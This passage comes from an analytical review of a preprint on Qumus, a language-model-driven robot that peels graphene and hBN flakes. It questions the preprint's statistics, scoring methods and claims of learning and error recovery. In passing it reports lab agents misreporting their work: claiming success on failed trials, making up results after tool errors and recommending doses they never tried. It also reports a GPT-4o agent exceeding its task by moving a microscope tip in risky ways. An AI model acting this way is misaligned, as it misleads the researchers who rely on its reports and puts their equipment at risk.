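The only evidence that Qumus made graphene, in the strict sense of a single layer, is the flake's colour. Shi and colleagues report no measurements by Raman spectroscopy or atomic-force microscopy, the two usual ways to check a flake's thickness.

A flake's colour is reasonable evidence of its thickness. Blake and colleagues showed that contrast rises in clear steps over the first few layers, and experimenters routinely choose flakes this way. If the flakes on many similar chips fall into distinct groups of shades, and single layers are visible on the oxide used, the faintest group is almost certainly the monolayers, because nothing is thinner than one layer.

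The calibration is the weak point, because Shi and colleagues do not explain how they decided which flakes in the training images were monolayers. If the "monolayer" benchmark came from a bilayer by mistake, the program would repeat the error on every chip.

The second look at 100x leaves this doubt in place because it still judges thickness by colour. If the calibration were wrong at both magnifications, the two labels would agree and both be wrong. The second look does help with other errors, since a small flake covers more pixels at high magnification and its average colour includes less of the blur around its edge.

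In Raman spectroscopy, a laser shines on the flake and an instrument records the small part of the returning light that has lost energy by making the atoms vibrate. Single-layer graphene produces one narrow, symmetrical peak at a shift of about 2,700 cm⁻¹ (inverse centimetres, a measure of the energy lost). In ordinary bilayer graphene, the same peak is broader and consists of several overlapping parts. The peak's shape therefore identifies a monolayer independently of how the flake looks on the chip. Defects in the crystal produce a separate peak near 1,350 cm⁻¹, so the measurement could also show whether the machine's massaging and peeling damage the graphene.

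An atomic-force microscope measures height directly, and each additional layer should add about 0.34 nanometres. The first layer can appear up to about a nanometre high, because water gets trapped beneath it and because graphene and oxide exert different forces on the tip. The measurement is most convincing at a step between layers within the same flake. The microscope would also show wrinkles and traces of glue that are hard to see in an ordinary image, which matter when building a device from the flake.

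The team would need to measure only a few flakes with each label, once, to link the benchmark colours to known thicknesses for that type of chip. It could then use the colour method for the rest.

Thickness matters more once someone uses the flake, because electrons behave differently in two layers than in one. A transistor made from a mislabelled bilayer would give puzzling measurements.

### Six language models, one request

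Shi and colleagues ran Qumus with models from six families: OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, xAI's Grok, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek. Each model tried five times to produce a graphene flake, given the same prompts. All six completed the task.

The stock check complicates a test like this because a successful run leaves a graphene flake in the store, and the next run could fill the same request from stock within minutes. The team presumably cleared the stock each time, since it describes the runs as complete experiments, but it does not explain how.

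Some models spent more of their steps reasoning and checking, while others moved to the hardware sooner. Shi and colleagues compare these differences to the personalities of human experimenters. They use the logs and final reports to score each model on seven measures. One measure involves tokens, the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes text.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
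| Consistency | Share of the five attempted runs that succeeded |
| Agent efficiency | Inverse of the time spent on reasoning and observation |
| Token efficiency | Inverse of the number of tokens read and written during a run |
| Bias for action | Share of steps that operated hardware or delegated an action |
| Caution | Share of steps spent on reasoning, observing, verifying or checking readiness before an action |
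| Protocol alignment | Judgment, on a five-point scale, of how closely the plan, delegation and order of steps followed the prompts |
| Report quality | Judgment, on a five-point scale, of the final report's accuracy, completeness, clarity and usefulness |

### What the scores can hide

For the five measures that come from counts and times, the best model scores 5 and the others are scored relative to it. Shi and colleagues do not give the formula, but the obvious one is 5 times the model's value divided by the best value. If model A uses 100,000 tokens and model B uses 200,000, their token efficiency scores are 5 and 2.5. Adding a third model that uses 50,000 would lower A's score to 2.5 and B's to 1.25, although neither model has changed. A score of 5 also doesn't guarantee quality. If the most reliable model had succeeded in only two runs out of five, it would still have received 5 for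 consistency.

Relative scores can also make a small difference look large. For example, one model might spend 4 minutes on reasoning and observation and another 8, while the machine's movements take 32 minutes in both runs. The first model would score 5 for agent efficiency and the second 2.5, but the second run would take only about 11% longer (40 minutes instead of 36).

Caution and bias for action measure nearly the same thing. Both are shares of the same steps, and most steps are either an action or some kind of thinking and checking. If every step were one or the other, the two shares would add up to 100%, so a single number would determine both scores on the chart. A model with 50% action steps would have 50% cautious steps, and a model with 40% would have 60%. After scaling, the first would score 5 for bias for action and 4.2 for caution, and the second would score 4 and 5. The real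 data may differ a little, for instance if a check made after an action falls in neither group.

Neither share measures whether the model checked the right things. An agent that reads the heater's status five times scores higher for caution than one that checks once whether there is a chip on the stage, even though the chip check is the one that could prevent a failed run.

The two judged scores have a different weakness, because Shi and colleagues do not say who gave them or whether the scorers knew which model had produced each run. Report quality is partly a matter of taste, so either could easily shift a score by a point. Protocol alignment depends on how well a model follows the team's own prompts, which require the lead agent, for example, to announce its plan before carrying it out. A model that skipped the announcement would presumably lose points even if it produced an equally good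 flake.

### How much can five runs prove?

Consistency is the measure that a laboratory would care about most, and five runs are very few for it. Suppose a model succeeds in all five. If its true success rate is p, and the runs are independent of one another, the probability of that record is p⁵. The usual 95% standard excludes any rate that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The lowest rate that survives is

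p = 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.55.

So a system that fails almost half the time could still have a perfect record. With four successes in five, the same calculation gives a lower bound of about 34% on the success rate.

Comparing models is harder still. One model might succeed in all five of its runs and another in three of five. If the models were equally reliable, eight successes in ten runs would still split this way, in the first model's favour, 22% of the time. The probability would fall below 5% only if the second model succeeded no more than once.

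The six models together provide stronger evidence about the system as a whole. If all 30 runs succeeded, we could be 95% confident that the average success rate across the models was at least 0.05^(1/30), or about 90%. That would be meaningful evidence about the hardware and the fixed code, which were the same in every run. But Shi and colleagues' statement that all six models accomplished the task doesn't quite establish that every run succeeded, because it could include a model that failed once or twice in five attempts. The runs also may not have been independent. If several used graphite from the same good crystal on the same dry day, they would tend to succeed together.

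To show a success rate of at least 90% for one model, the team would need 29 successes in a row. At 40 minutes each, these runs would take about 19 hours of machine time, which seems practical for a robot that needs no supervision.

In other laboratory work, the choice of model has made a large difference. *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents* (2025) reports tests of AILA, an agent that operates an atomic-force microscope. Its success rate was 65% with GPT-4o, 45.7% with a Claude model, 37.3% with a Llama model and 32.8% with GPT-3.5. GPT-4o also used the fewest tokens, about 2,900 per task compared with 6,900 for Llama. Llama was the fastest, at about 7 seconds per task, but had only the third-highest success rate.

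Those models are much older than the ones in Qumus, which probably explains part of the contrast. The task may explain more of it. For a plain graphene flake, Qumus has one ready-made procedure for peeling and another for searching, and the model has to call them in the right order with sensible settings. The samples are also too small to be sure of the contrast. A system with AILA's best success rate of 65% would complete five runs out of five about 12% of the time.

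Shi and colleagues do not report a run without a language model, which would be a useful comparison. In such a run, a short script would call the peeling and searching procedures with standard settings and repeat them until it found a flake. If the script succeeded as often as the six models, the language model's contribution to this task would be interpreting the request and writing the report, which is convenient for the user but has little to do with making graphene.

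The choice of model should matter more when there is no standard answer, because the model then has to interpret a disappointing result and decide what to change. Shi and colleagues describe two such cases in detail, each with a single model. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to search for a larger flake and Gemini Pro 3 to recover from errors.

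## Did it learn to make a larger flake?

Shi and colleagues cleared all of Qumus's experimental history, then gave it the request "I want a graphene flake larger than 200 µm²". A square of that area is about 14 micrometres on a side. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose four settings: the temperature of the heated chip, how long the chip stays hot, the number of massages and the speed at which the tape comes off. Qumus reached the goal on its fifth run, after a little more than four hours, without human help.

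Claude began with a recipe based on general knowledge, and the result fell just short of the target. It then tried other settings, which gave much lower yields, so it moved back towards the recipes that had done better. The fifth run produced a large enough flake. Shi and colleagues call this a representative run, which suggests they made others, but they do not say how many or how those ended.

Graphene-Info gives the area of the final flake as 245 µm². The flake probably met the 200 µm² target, since lengths in the microscope image would have to be overestimated by about 10% to bring the true area down to 200 µm². The target was modest. Courtney and colleagues write that the best flakes for twisted stacks are typically larger than 400 µm², and one of their wafers had a single layer of 1,150 µm². A plain transistor needs less, and Graphene-Info reasonably describes 200 µm² as a realistic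 size for devices.

### What the four settings do

The settings act mainly on the glue. In most calculations, the energy binding neighbouring graphite layers is 40 to 60 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom. The heat energy in graphite is only about 13.5 meV per atom at 27 °C and 25 meV at 127 °C. Courtney and colleagues therefore expect heat to soften the glue without loosening the layers.

A warm polymer flows as far in a short time as a cooler one does in a long time. Physicists call this time-temperature superposition and write it as

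G(t, T) = G(t/a, T₀).

G is the stiffness of the glue after a time t at temperature T, T₀ is a reference temperature, and the factor a depends on T. Suppose the glue flows four times as fast at 100 °C as at 80 °C. With 80 °C as the reference, a is then ¼, and one minute at 100 °C has the same effect as four minutes at 80 °C. Raising the temperature therefore has partly the same effect as heating for longer, so Qumus had fewer different recipes to choose from than four independent settings would give.

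Massaging should also help the glue flow around the crystals. The Stanford machine pressed on every wafer with about 29 kilopascals, so its results cannot show how much the pressing matters. A person typically presses with 1 to 10 kilopascals. Peeling speed matters because this kind of glue behaves more like a solid when pulled quickly and more like a thick liquid when pulled slowly.

Courtney and colleagues varied temperature and peeling speed on their 33 wafers. They counted "useful" flakes, meaning single layers larger than 200 µm² and separate from other material. Their size threshold happens to match the one in the Qumus request.

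| Setting | Wafers | Useful flakes per wafer | Median area of a useful flake (µm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 °C | 21 | 10 ± 5 | 300 |
| 65 °C | 8 | 14 ± 4 | 320 |
| 105 °C | 4 | 11 ± 4 | 320 |
| 1 µm/s | 7 | 12 ± 4 | 320 |
| 10 µm/s | 9 | 13 ± 4 | 300 |
| 100 µm/s | 11 | 10 ± 5 | 320 |
| 1 cm/s | 6 | 8 ± 5 | 310 |

Moderate heat and slow peeling gave somewhat more flakes, but six of the twelve combinations of temperature and speed had only one wafer. Temperature had a correlation of 0.20 with the number of useful flakes per wafer, accounting for 4% of the variation. The correlation rose to 0.41, or about 17% of the variation, when the group divided the number of flakes by the area of graphite on the tape. The median area of a flake had a correlation of 0.08 with temperature and −0.07 with speed, so neither setting accounted for even 1% of the variation.

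A better recipe may therefore produce more flakes without making the typical flake larger. That would still help Qumus, because a chip with more flakes is more likely to have a large one.

The group considered peeling time and leftover glue as well as the number of flakes when choosing a recipe. They preferred to peel at 100 µm/s without heating, which takes about eight minutes per wafer. Peeling at 1 µm/s takes more than 13 hours and, like heating, leaves more glue behind. The request to Qumus mentioned only area, so a large flake surrounded by glue would have counted as a success.

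Settings can also affect the quality of a flake. *Advanced mechanical exfoliation method and optical property improvement for 2D semiconductors* (Idehara, Matano and Matsuda) reports that a very slow robotic transfer, at 0.01 millimetres per second, reduced mechanical stress in molybdenum disulfide, a layered semiconductor, and made single layers emit 2.7 times as much light. *Automated Mechanical Exfoliation* (Davydov, Krylyuk and colleagues, 2019) reports that changing the force and lift-off speed of a programmed machine improved the peeling of similar crystals. Neither result applies directly to graphene, but both give reason to expect that machine control of peeling can help.

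Qumus searched over temperature, time, massages and speed, which left out some conditions that matter. For example, Courtney and colleagues report that cleaning the chip with an oxygen plasma has a significant effect on the yield, although they did not do it themselves.

### Where did the first recipe come from?

If each of the four settings had five levels, there would be 5⁴ = 625 possible recipes. Qumus's five runs would cover 0.8% of them, so its success depended heavily on starting with good settings. Trying every recipe once, at 50 minutes each, would take about 520 hours, or three weeks without a break, and one chip per recipe is too few when identical settings give such different results.

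Published protocols probably helped it with that. *Recommendations and tools to enable reproducibility in 2D materials research* (2024) includes a detailed protocol for peeling graphene. It calls for rubbing the tape with a blunt object and heating the chip to 100 °C for one to two minutes, because at that temperature Scotch tape is soft enough to press the flakes against the surface but does not melt. A language model that has read such protocols can propose sensible values for at least three of the four settings before peeling anything.

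The Project Manager could also search the literature, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the strong first guess probably reflects knowledge in the model's training data. They write that clearing the history forced Qumus to begin "from scratch", but this removed only the laboratory's own records, and Qumus could still draw on two decades of other people's experience. Using that knowledge is reasonable, since a new student would start in much the same position, but it makes a good recipe weak evidence of learning unless the recipe is clearly better than the one Qumus started with.

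### How a statistical optimiser would search

Bayesian optimisation is an established method for searching when trials are slow and results are noisy. It estimates how well every recipe would do and how uncertain each estimate is, then updates both after each trial. A common version uses a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar recipes give similar results.

Let m be the area expected from any recipe before the first trial, s the uncertainty about a recipe's true average, and n the random scatter from chip to chip. After one trial with result y, the estimate for another recipe and the uncertainty σ of that estimate are

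μ = m + ρ (y − m) s²/(s² + n²),

σ² = s² [1 − ρ² s²/(s² + n²)].

The number ρ expresses how similar the two recipes are, from 0 for unrelated recipes to 1 for the same recipe. If the results follow a bell curve, the probability that the next chip passes 200 µm² is

P = 1 − Φ((200 − μ)/√(σ² + n²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

As an invented example, suppose the largest flake on a chip is expected to measure 150 µm², and s and n are both 50 µm². The first chip then gives a near miss of 190 µm².

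| Next recipe | ρ | Estimate μ (µm²) | Uncertainty σ (µm²) | Chance of passing 200 µm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same again | 1 | 170 | 35 | 31% |
| A similar one | 0.5 | 160 | 47 | 28% |
| An unrelated one | 0 | 150 | 50 | 24% |

The near miss hardly changes the odds. The chip did 40 µm² better than expected, but because results vary so much, only half of that difference is added to the method's estimate for the recipe. An optimiser may also test a more uncertain recipe instead of the one with the best odds, because the result will improve its later choices.

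*Autonomous robotic mechanical exfoliation of two-dimensional semiconductors combined with Bayesian optimization* (Yang, Idehara and colleagues, 2024) describes using this method with a robot that peels two-dimensional semiconductors. Shi and colleagues did not try a Bayesian optimiser on Qumus, so their experiment cannot show whether a language model needs fewer chips than the optimiser to find a good recipe.

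A plain optimiser starts with no information about tape, so unless a person narrows the ranges, it uses its early trials on obviously bad recipes. A language model can skip those, and it can use observations that are hard to put into a formula, such as "there is glue all over the chip". It also writes down its reasons, which a physicist can check and dispute.

But a language model has no built-in estimate of how much of a result is due to chance. After one bad chip, it may abandon a good recipe and give a plausible explanation of why the recipe was bad. An optimiser with a sensible value for n would give the same chip less weight. Letting the language model propose the ranges and the statistical method choose within them seems more promising than using either alone.

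### Learning or luck?

Anyone who peels enough chips will eventually find a large flake. Suppose every reasonable recipe gives one larger than 200 µm² one time in five. The probability of at least one success in five tries is then

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%,

even if the machine ignores all its earlier results.

The Stanford wafers give a rough idea of the real odds. They carried 1,030 single layers larger than 200 µm² on 825 square centimetres, or about 1.25 per square centimetre. If flakes land at random, a chip of one square centimetre has a 71% chance (1 − e^(−1.25)) of carrying at least one such layer. If only free-standing flakes count, the density falls to 0.43 per square centimetre and the chance to 35%. Five chips would then have an 88% chance of including at least one success. These figures are averages over all the wafers, including those made with bad recipes.

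Qumus's first four runs all failed. If each run peeled one chip with a 71% chance of success, four failures in a row would happen less than 1% of the time, so its chips were probably smaller or poorer than the Stanford ones. With a 35% chance, they would happen 18% of the time, which would not be unusual. The comparison is weak evidence, because the Stanford group also loaded its tape by hand and Qumus did not, but it suggests that a success within five runs needs no special explanation.

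The order of the results is also weak evidence of learning. If the chance of success stayed at 20%, the probability of four failures followed by a success would be 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or about 8%. If Qumus learned quickly and its chance rose from 20% to 60% in steps of 10 percentage points, the probability would be about 10%. The sequence is therefore only about 1.2 times as likely with fast learning as with none.

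The yields of the individual runs are more informative than success or failure alone, and they are the best argument that Claude responded sensibly to evidence. It changed course after poor results and went back to what had worked. But a near miss on the first try is partly luck, and a second chip made with the same recipe would probably have looked worse too. The new settings may have caused the poor results that followed, or the tape may have had a smaller amount of good graphite on it. Since Qumus succeeded after returning towards its more productive recipes, it might have done as well by repeating the first one.

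An experienced physicist might well have done the same. After a near miss with a standard recipe, physicists with that experience would often peel a few more chips before changing anything.

Three controls would help to separate learning from luck:

- Repeat the first and the final recipe many times, and compare their yields.
- Run the search with one fixed recipe, and record how many chips it takes to pass 200 µm².
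- Run it with settings chosen at random within the same limits.

Shi and colleagues report none of these. The repeats would show whether the final recipe is really better. The fixed recipe is the most important test of learning, because a search that adapts to its results should beat one that can't. Random settings would show how much the choice of settings matters. If random choices also succeed within about five runs, neither the model's knowledge nor its reasoning contributed much.

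The repeats need not take long. Suppose the first recipe succeeds on 20% of chips and the final one on 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the team would need about 23 chips for each recipe, or roughly 38 hours of machine time. Detecting a smaller improvement, from 20% to 40%, would take about 80 chips for each recipe and more than 130 hours. *High-Throughput Evaluation of Mechanical Exfoliation Using Optical Classification of Two-Dimensional Materials* (2025) points out that exfoliation has an inherently low yield, so improving the process requires analysing large numbers of samples.

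The team could get more information from each chip by counting all the single layers and measuring their areas, instead of recording only whether one flake passed the threshold. Qumus's flake-recognition software already outlines every candidate. The team could also press neighbouring parts of the same tape onto two chips and process them with different recipes. Courtney and colleagues suspect that differences between tapes cause most of the variation in results, and this paired comparison would remove much of that variation.

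### Hypothesis testing or tuning?

Shi and colleagues consider Qumus an experimentalist because of this experiment. They define an experimentalist as a system that can reason, form hypotheses, design experiments to test them, observe and analyse the results, and repeat the cycle until it reaches a goal or conclusion. They treat the first recipe as a hypothesis and each later run as a test of new values suggested by earlier observations. By contrast, they describe previous machines for handling two-dimensional materials as automated tools unable to "reason, hypothesize, or iterate".

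The contrast is too sharp, because Shi and colleagues include the robot of Yang and colleagues among those machines. That robot used Bayesian optimisation, in which each trial depends on the results of earlier ones, with no language model involved. Claude added reasoning in words and knowledge from outside the experiment.

Others describe the search more modestly. Graphene-Info calls it "iterative closed-loop optimization", and The Quantum Insider calls it open-ended optimisation. The Quantum Insider adds that making flakes and basic transistor structures does not yet amount to independent scientific insight. Even "open-ended" is too strong, because people chose the four settings, their limits and a numerical target beforehand.

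Tuning seems the better word. "This recipe will give a larger flake" is a hypothesis in the loose sense that it can be false, but it doesn't explain why the recipe should work, and if it fails, the experimenter learns little about anything beyond that recipe. Five runs are just enough to try a starting recipe and then change each of the four settings once, with no repeats, so they could hardly have shown which setting made the difference. Physicists also do a great deal of tuning at the bench, and a machine that does it overnight would be welcome in most laboratories.

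Qumus could use the settings it already has to test a more ambitious hypothesis, that heat and time affect the yield of flakes only through the flow of the glue. If so, a short time at a high temperature should give the same yield as a suitably longer time at a lower one. A physicist could measure the flow of the glue separately, predict which combinations of time and temperature should match, and ask Qumus to peel a few dozen chips with each combination. A clear difference in yield would mean heating does something else as well, such as driving water off the chip.

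## How does it recover from errors?

Peeling, searching and stacking take many steps, and a long procedure can fail often even if each step rarely does. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, and a single failure ruins the result, the whole procedure succeeds with probability

P = pⁿ.

Qumus's transistor run had 30 steps. If each step worked 95% of the time, such a run would succeed about 21% of the time (0.95³⁰). For it to succeed 90% of the time, each step would have to work about 99.65% of the time.

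Results from a real laboratory robot fit this formula closely. In *BioAgent*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a two-armed machine that pipettes liquids, uncaps tubes and loads culture plates. They tested each of 25 individual skills 50 times and measured an average success rate of 96.9%. At that rate, the formula predicts that the robot will complete 53% of runs of a 20-step task and 38% of runs of a 31-step task. Without any recovery, it completed 54% and 40%.

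With recovery, it completed 66% and 58%. The robot could repeat a failed step, or first restore the conditions the step needed, for example by straightening a tube before tightening its cap again. In a separate test of 40 runs per setting, the robot completed the shorter task 20 times without recovery, 22 times when it could repeat steps, and 26 times when it could also restore conditions. It completed the longer task 14, 19 and 21 times, respectively.

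A robot can recover only from failures that it notices. Suppose it notices a share d of its failed steps and can repeat each of them once, with the same chance of success as before. Each step then succeeds with probability p + (1 − p)dp. For steps that work 95% of the time, this gives:

| Share of failures noticed | Success per step | Success over 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 21% |
| 50% | 97.4% | 45% |
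| 80% | 98.8% | 70% |
| All | 99.75% | 93% |

A single repeat is enough to make a poor procedure a good one, but only if the robot notices nearly every failure.

### The missing chip

Shi and colleagues describe recovery in one experiment, in which Qumus was asked for hBN and used Gemini Pro 3 as its language model. While Qumus was processing a freshly peeled chip, a person took the chip away without telling the system, and the workflow failed. Qumus used the overhead cameras to confirm that the chip was gone, then made a new plan to peel another one.

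Shi and colleagues write that Qumus detected the problem through computer vision. Their caption mentions the failed workflow first, so Qumus may have used its cameras only to diagnose the failure, not to detect it. The difference would matter in a more delicate operation, because if the agents look at the bench only after a step fails, the machine may already have lowered a stamp onto an empty stage.

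A camera program trained on the same bench can easily tell whether a chip is present, but judging whether a whole operation went well is much harder. In *LabRobFail*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated a chemistry laboratory, planted faults such as slipping objects and skipped steps, and asked models that can read images whether anything had gone wrong. GPT-5.4 was right 52% of the time, barely better than chance. A model they trained on such failures reached 91%, but only 71% when both the objects and the scene were new to it. Used as a live supervisor, the trained model raised success rates by 4 to 16 percentage points across eight tests, but even with this help, the better of the two robot controllers poured a liquid successfully in only 48% of attempts.

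A chip can vanish because someone has a hand inside the machine, as happened here, and pausing to ask would then be safer than peeling a new one. Peeling a new chip makes sense if the old one has slipped off the stage. Zhang and colleagues' robot ends a run if it is still uncertain after looking again.

### The wrong label

On the replacement chip, the Processing Agent gave the material as graphene instead of hBN. The Quantum Insider calls this a hallucination, meaning a language model's confident false statement. Nobody had planned the error, so the recovery that followed is more convincing than recovery from a staged one.

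The label determined which benchmark colours the flake-recognition program used. With the graphene colours, the program could not have recorded any hBN, however good the flakes on the chip were. Qumus saw that the database contained no hBN flake, peeled another chip with changed settings, searched it and found hBN.

The lead agent had good reason to check the database, because agents are poor judges of their own success. *From Language to Action* (2026) reports tests of several language models that controlled a simulated robot. Every model that failed any trials claimed success in some of them, and DeepSeek V3.1 did so in all of its failed trials. According to *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents sometimes make up a result even when a tool returns a clear error message. A made-up hBN flake would have had no entry in Qumus's database.

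### Did Qumus find the mistake or outlive it?

Shi and colleagues write that Qumus "analyzed the situation" before it started again, but the remedy suggests that it did not identify the wrong label. If it had, the obvious next step would have been to search the same chip again with the hBN colours, which needs no peeling. Changing the peeling settings makes sense if a chip has too few flakes, but not if the label is wrong. Qumus most likely concluded that the peeling had gone badly, and the Processing Agent happened to use the right label the next time. Graphene-Info describes the episode as "correcting a mislabelled hBN flake", which goes further than the preprint.

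Starting again works well against random mistakes. If the agent mislabels one search in ten, and the mistakes are independent, it would mislabel three in a row only once in a thousand times. Starting again doesn't help if the cause persists, for instance if a stored workflow has "graphene" as its default material. Every new chip would then fail in the same way, and the machine could keep using up chips while the agents adjusted a peeling recipe that wasn't the problem.

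The rejected chip may well have held good hBN. If Qumus kept the microscope images, the team could check by running the recognition program on them again with the hBN colours. Rejecting the chip probably wasted less than an hour of machine time and a little crystal, but the waste would be more serious with a rare material.

The mistake may also have left false records. Since the program gives each region the nearest label available, it could have stored a thin piece of hBN as graphene. Shi and colleagues call the search a null outcome but do not say whether it added any graphene entries. If it did, Qumus might later use a stored piece of hBN when graphene is requested. The settings used for that chip may also be recorded as yielding no hBN, which could lead the Project Manager to avoid a good recipe in later runs.

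Ordinary code could prevent this error. Qumus already reads each crystal's name from a QR code, so the search could take the material's name from the chip's record instead of having the language model fill it in.

Two recoveries are also too few to show how often Qumus recovers. A system that recovers from only 22% of its errors would have a 5% chance of recovering from two out of two. *When to Intervene?* (2026) measured the rate for agents that work on computers. In desktop tasks, agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered by themselves from 45.6% of their errors, and those using the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%. In web tasks, agents recovered from 66 of 201 errors. Qumus may do better because its procedures are fixed and it can check the bench with a camera, but nobody has measured this.

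### Errors that leave no gap

In both of Qumus's failures, something was visibly missing, first a chip from the stage and then an entry from the database. A misjudged thickness is harder to notice because the entry looks normal. If the program labels a bilayer as a monolayer, the lead agent finds an entry that matches the user's request, reports success and has no reason to check again.

*An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) calls this a silent error and gives an example from computer simulations of moving atoms, which advance in tiny time steps. Suppose a user asks for steps of 2 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second). If the agent chooses 1 femtosecond instead, the simulation only takes longer. If it chooses 3, the program still finishes and produces plausible data, but the physics is wrong.

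Silent errors also occur in physical work. In Zhang and colleagues' 40-run tests with full recovery, 51 runs completed every step, but four of those failed the final inspection, which caught problems that the robot's checks at each step had missed. For Qumus, a comparable inspection would be a Raman measurement of the finished flake. Peeling another chip would not help if the benchmark colours were wrong.

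A warning about bad data often does not stop an agent from giving a wrong answer. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports on agents that received well-formed but wrong data from online services, along with a warning that the result looked suspect. Many agents mentioned the warning, yet 70.1% of their answers were still wrong. A short instruction that allowed "cannot be determined" as an answer reduced the error rate to 18.2%. When the surrounding software withheld the suspect value, the rate fell to 1.7%.

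Qumus could use the same approach for thickness. The recognition program could leave a region unlabelled if its colour is too far from every benchmark. Some errors that now go unnoticed would then appear as gaps in the database, which Qumus has already shown it can respond to. This would not reveal errors in the benchmarks themselves.

### Agents at an atomic-force microscope

Researchers have tested other laboratory agents much more systematically. In *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*, Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) gave 100 tasks on a real instrument to AILA, the agent whose success rates ranged from 32.8% to 65% depending on the model. They ran each task three times. Of these tasks, 69 needed more than one tool and 17 needed more than one agent. With GPT-4o, AILA succeeded in 88.3% of the tasks that relied only on the instrument's documentation,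 but in 23.3% of those that also required analysis.

GPT-4o failed in 29% of individual trials. Faulty code caused most of these failures (21.7% of all trials), followed by departures from instructions (5.7%), choosing the wrong agent (1.3%) and choosing the wrong tool (0.3%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed in 51.6% of trials, mostly because it assigned work to the wrong agent. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the kinds of failure are more informative than the rates.

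Faulty code usually stops the program with an error message. AILA could read the message and try to correct the code up to 20 times, but faulty code was still GPT-4o's most common failure. An error message is therefore not enough if the model cannot identify the cause.

Failures also seem to have been concentrated in certain tasks. Mandal and colleagues write that a task counted as a success only if all three trials succeeded, and GPT-4o passed 65% of tasks on that rule. If its failures had been spread evenly across tasks, a 71% success rate per trial would have given only 0.71³, or about 36%. The comparison is rough, because some of the other models' published rates are not whole percentages, as they would be if they were simple counts out of 100 tasks. If the same tasks do fail each time, restarting them would seldom help.

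Qumus's agents call ready-made procedures instead of writing code for the hardware, so they should largely avoid AILA's most common failure. They can still choose a wrong setting, as happened in the hBN experiment, or do more than the user asked, which Mandal and colleagues call "sleepwalking". In one case, GPT-4o was supposed only to change the cantilever, the tiny arm that carries the microscope's tip, but it also moved the tip in potentially risky ways. In another, it was supposed to take an image and calculate friction, but it added further actions. Sometimes the final result was still correct, so checking only the outcome would have missed the problem.

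To limit the damage, the group withheld the instructions for critical operations such as laser alignment and allowed new code only for analysing images. Qumus's operating limits have a similar purpose.

Mandal and colleagues also compared a team of agents with a single agent that had all the tools, which has not yet been done for Qumus. On ten of the tasks, with three trials each, a team of GPT-4o agents succeeded 70% of the time and a single GPT-4o agent 58%. The gap is about four trials out of 30 and could easily be due to chance.

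### Agents at a deposition reactor

Atomic layer deposition grows a thin film by exposing a surface to two gases in turn. Each gas stops reacting once it has used up the available places on the surface, so a longer dose adds nothing after that. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026), a review of ways to test laboratory agents, reports how well nine language models wrote commands for an atomic layer deposition reactor. Instruction tasks named the gases to use. Identification tasks named only the film, such as alumina, and the model had to work out the gases. A score of 1 means the commands were entirely correct.

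| Model | Instruction | Identification |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| o1 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| o3 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.88 | 0.84 |

Some errors were malformed commands, which the software would reject. Others were valid commands for the wrong gases, which a reactor would carry out, just as Qumus's search accepted the label "graphene". Models did worse on processes that are rare in the literature, and Qumus would face a similar difficulty with the thousands of layered crystals that nobody has peeled. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored below the older Claude Sonnet 4 on both kinds of task, so a newer model was not always safer.

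The review also recommends testing whether agents fail safely, including whether they stop, ask for clarification and avoid harmful actions when uncertain. Shi and colleagues report no such test of Qumus.

An experiment on a simulated reactor shows how an error can go unnoticed through a whole series of trials. Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, asked agents to find the shortest doses that still give full growth. In the main tests, with OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, the agents reported success in every run but one, and the median growth was only 2% below the true maximum. But in one set of ten runs, three agents recommended doses they had never tried.

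The simulation could also include a hidden flaw, a slow extra reaction that kept adding material as long as the first gas flowed. Although the agents' instructions included a warning that growth might never level off, the agents noticed the flaw in only 3 of ten runs when it was weakest, 6 of ten at the middle strength and 5 of ten when it was strongest.

The weakest version of the flaw added 3 ångströms a minute (an ångström is a tenth of a nanometre), or 0.05 ångströms per second of dosing. A two-second dose therefore added only about 0.1 ångströms, which is easy to overlook when normal growth is about 1 ångström per cycle, while a 15-second dose added about 0.75. The runs that missed the flaw tended to be those that tried only shorter doses. Yanguas-Gil found the models' reasoning largely sound, but it was based on too narrow a selection of data by the agents. A fixed rule requiring one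 very long dose in every run would probably expose the flaw, whichever language model was used.

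## How did it assemble the transistor?

The most complex request that Shi and colleagues describe was "Can you give me a graphene transistor?" Qumus already had graphene flakes in its store from earlier work, and a person had loaded a silicon chip with metal contacts and registered it in the database, so the only missing material was hBN.

People drew the contact pattern with an electron beam (electron-beam lithography), then etched the exposed areas and deposited gold there. The etching probably sank the gold into the oxide, which would help a one-atom-thick sheet lie flat across the edges, but Shi and colleagues do not give a depth.

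The lead agent consulted the Project Manager and settled on a structure. From top to bottom, it consists of:

| Layer | Purpose | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| hBN | Covers the graphene, and lifts it during the transfer | Qumus, during the run |
| Graphene | Channel | Qumus, before the run |
| Gold contacts | Carry current into and out of the graphene | People |
| Silicon dioxide | Insulates the graphene from the gate | Part of the supplied chip |
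| Conducting silicon | Back gate | Part of the supplied chip |

The supplied chip already had gold contacts on its surface and a gate underneath, so Qumus only had to lay graphene across the contacts and cover it.

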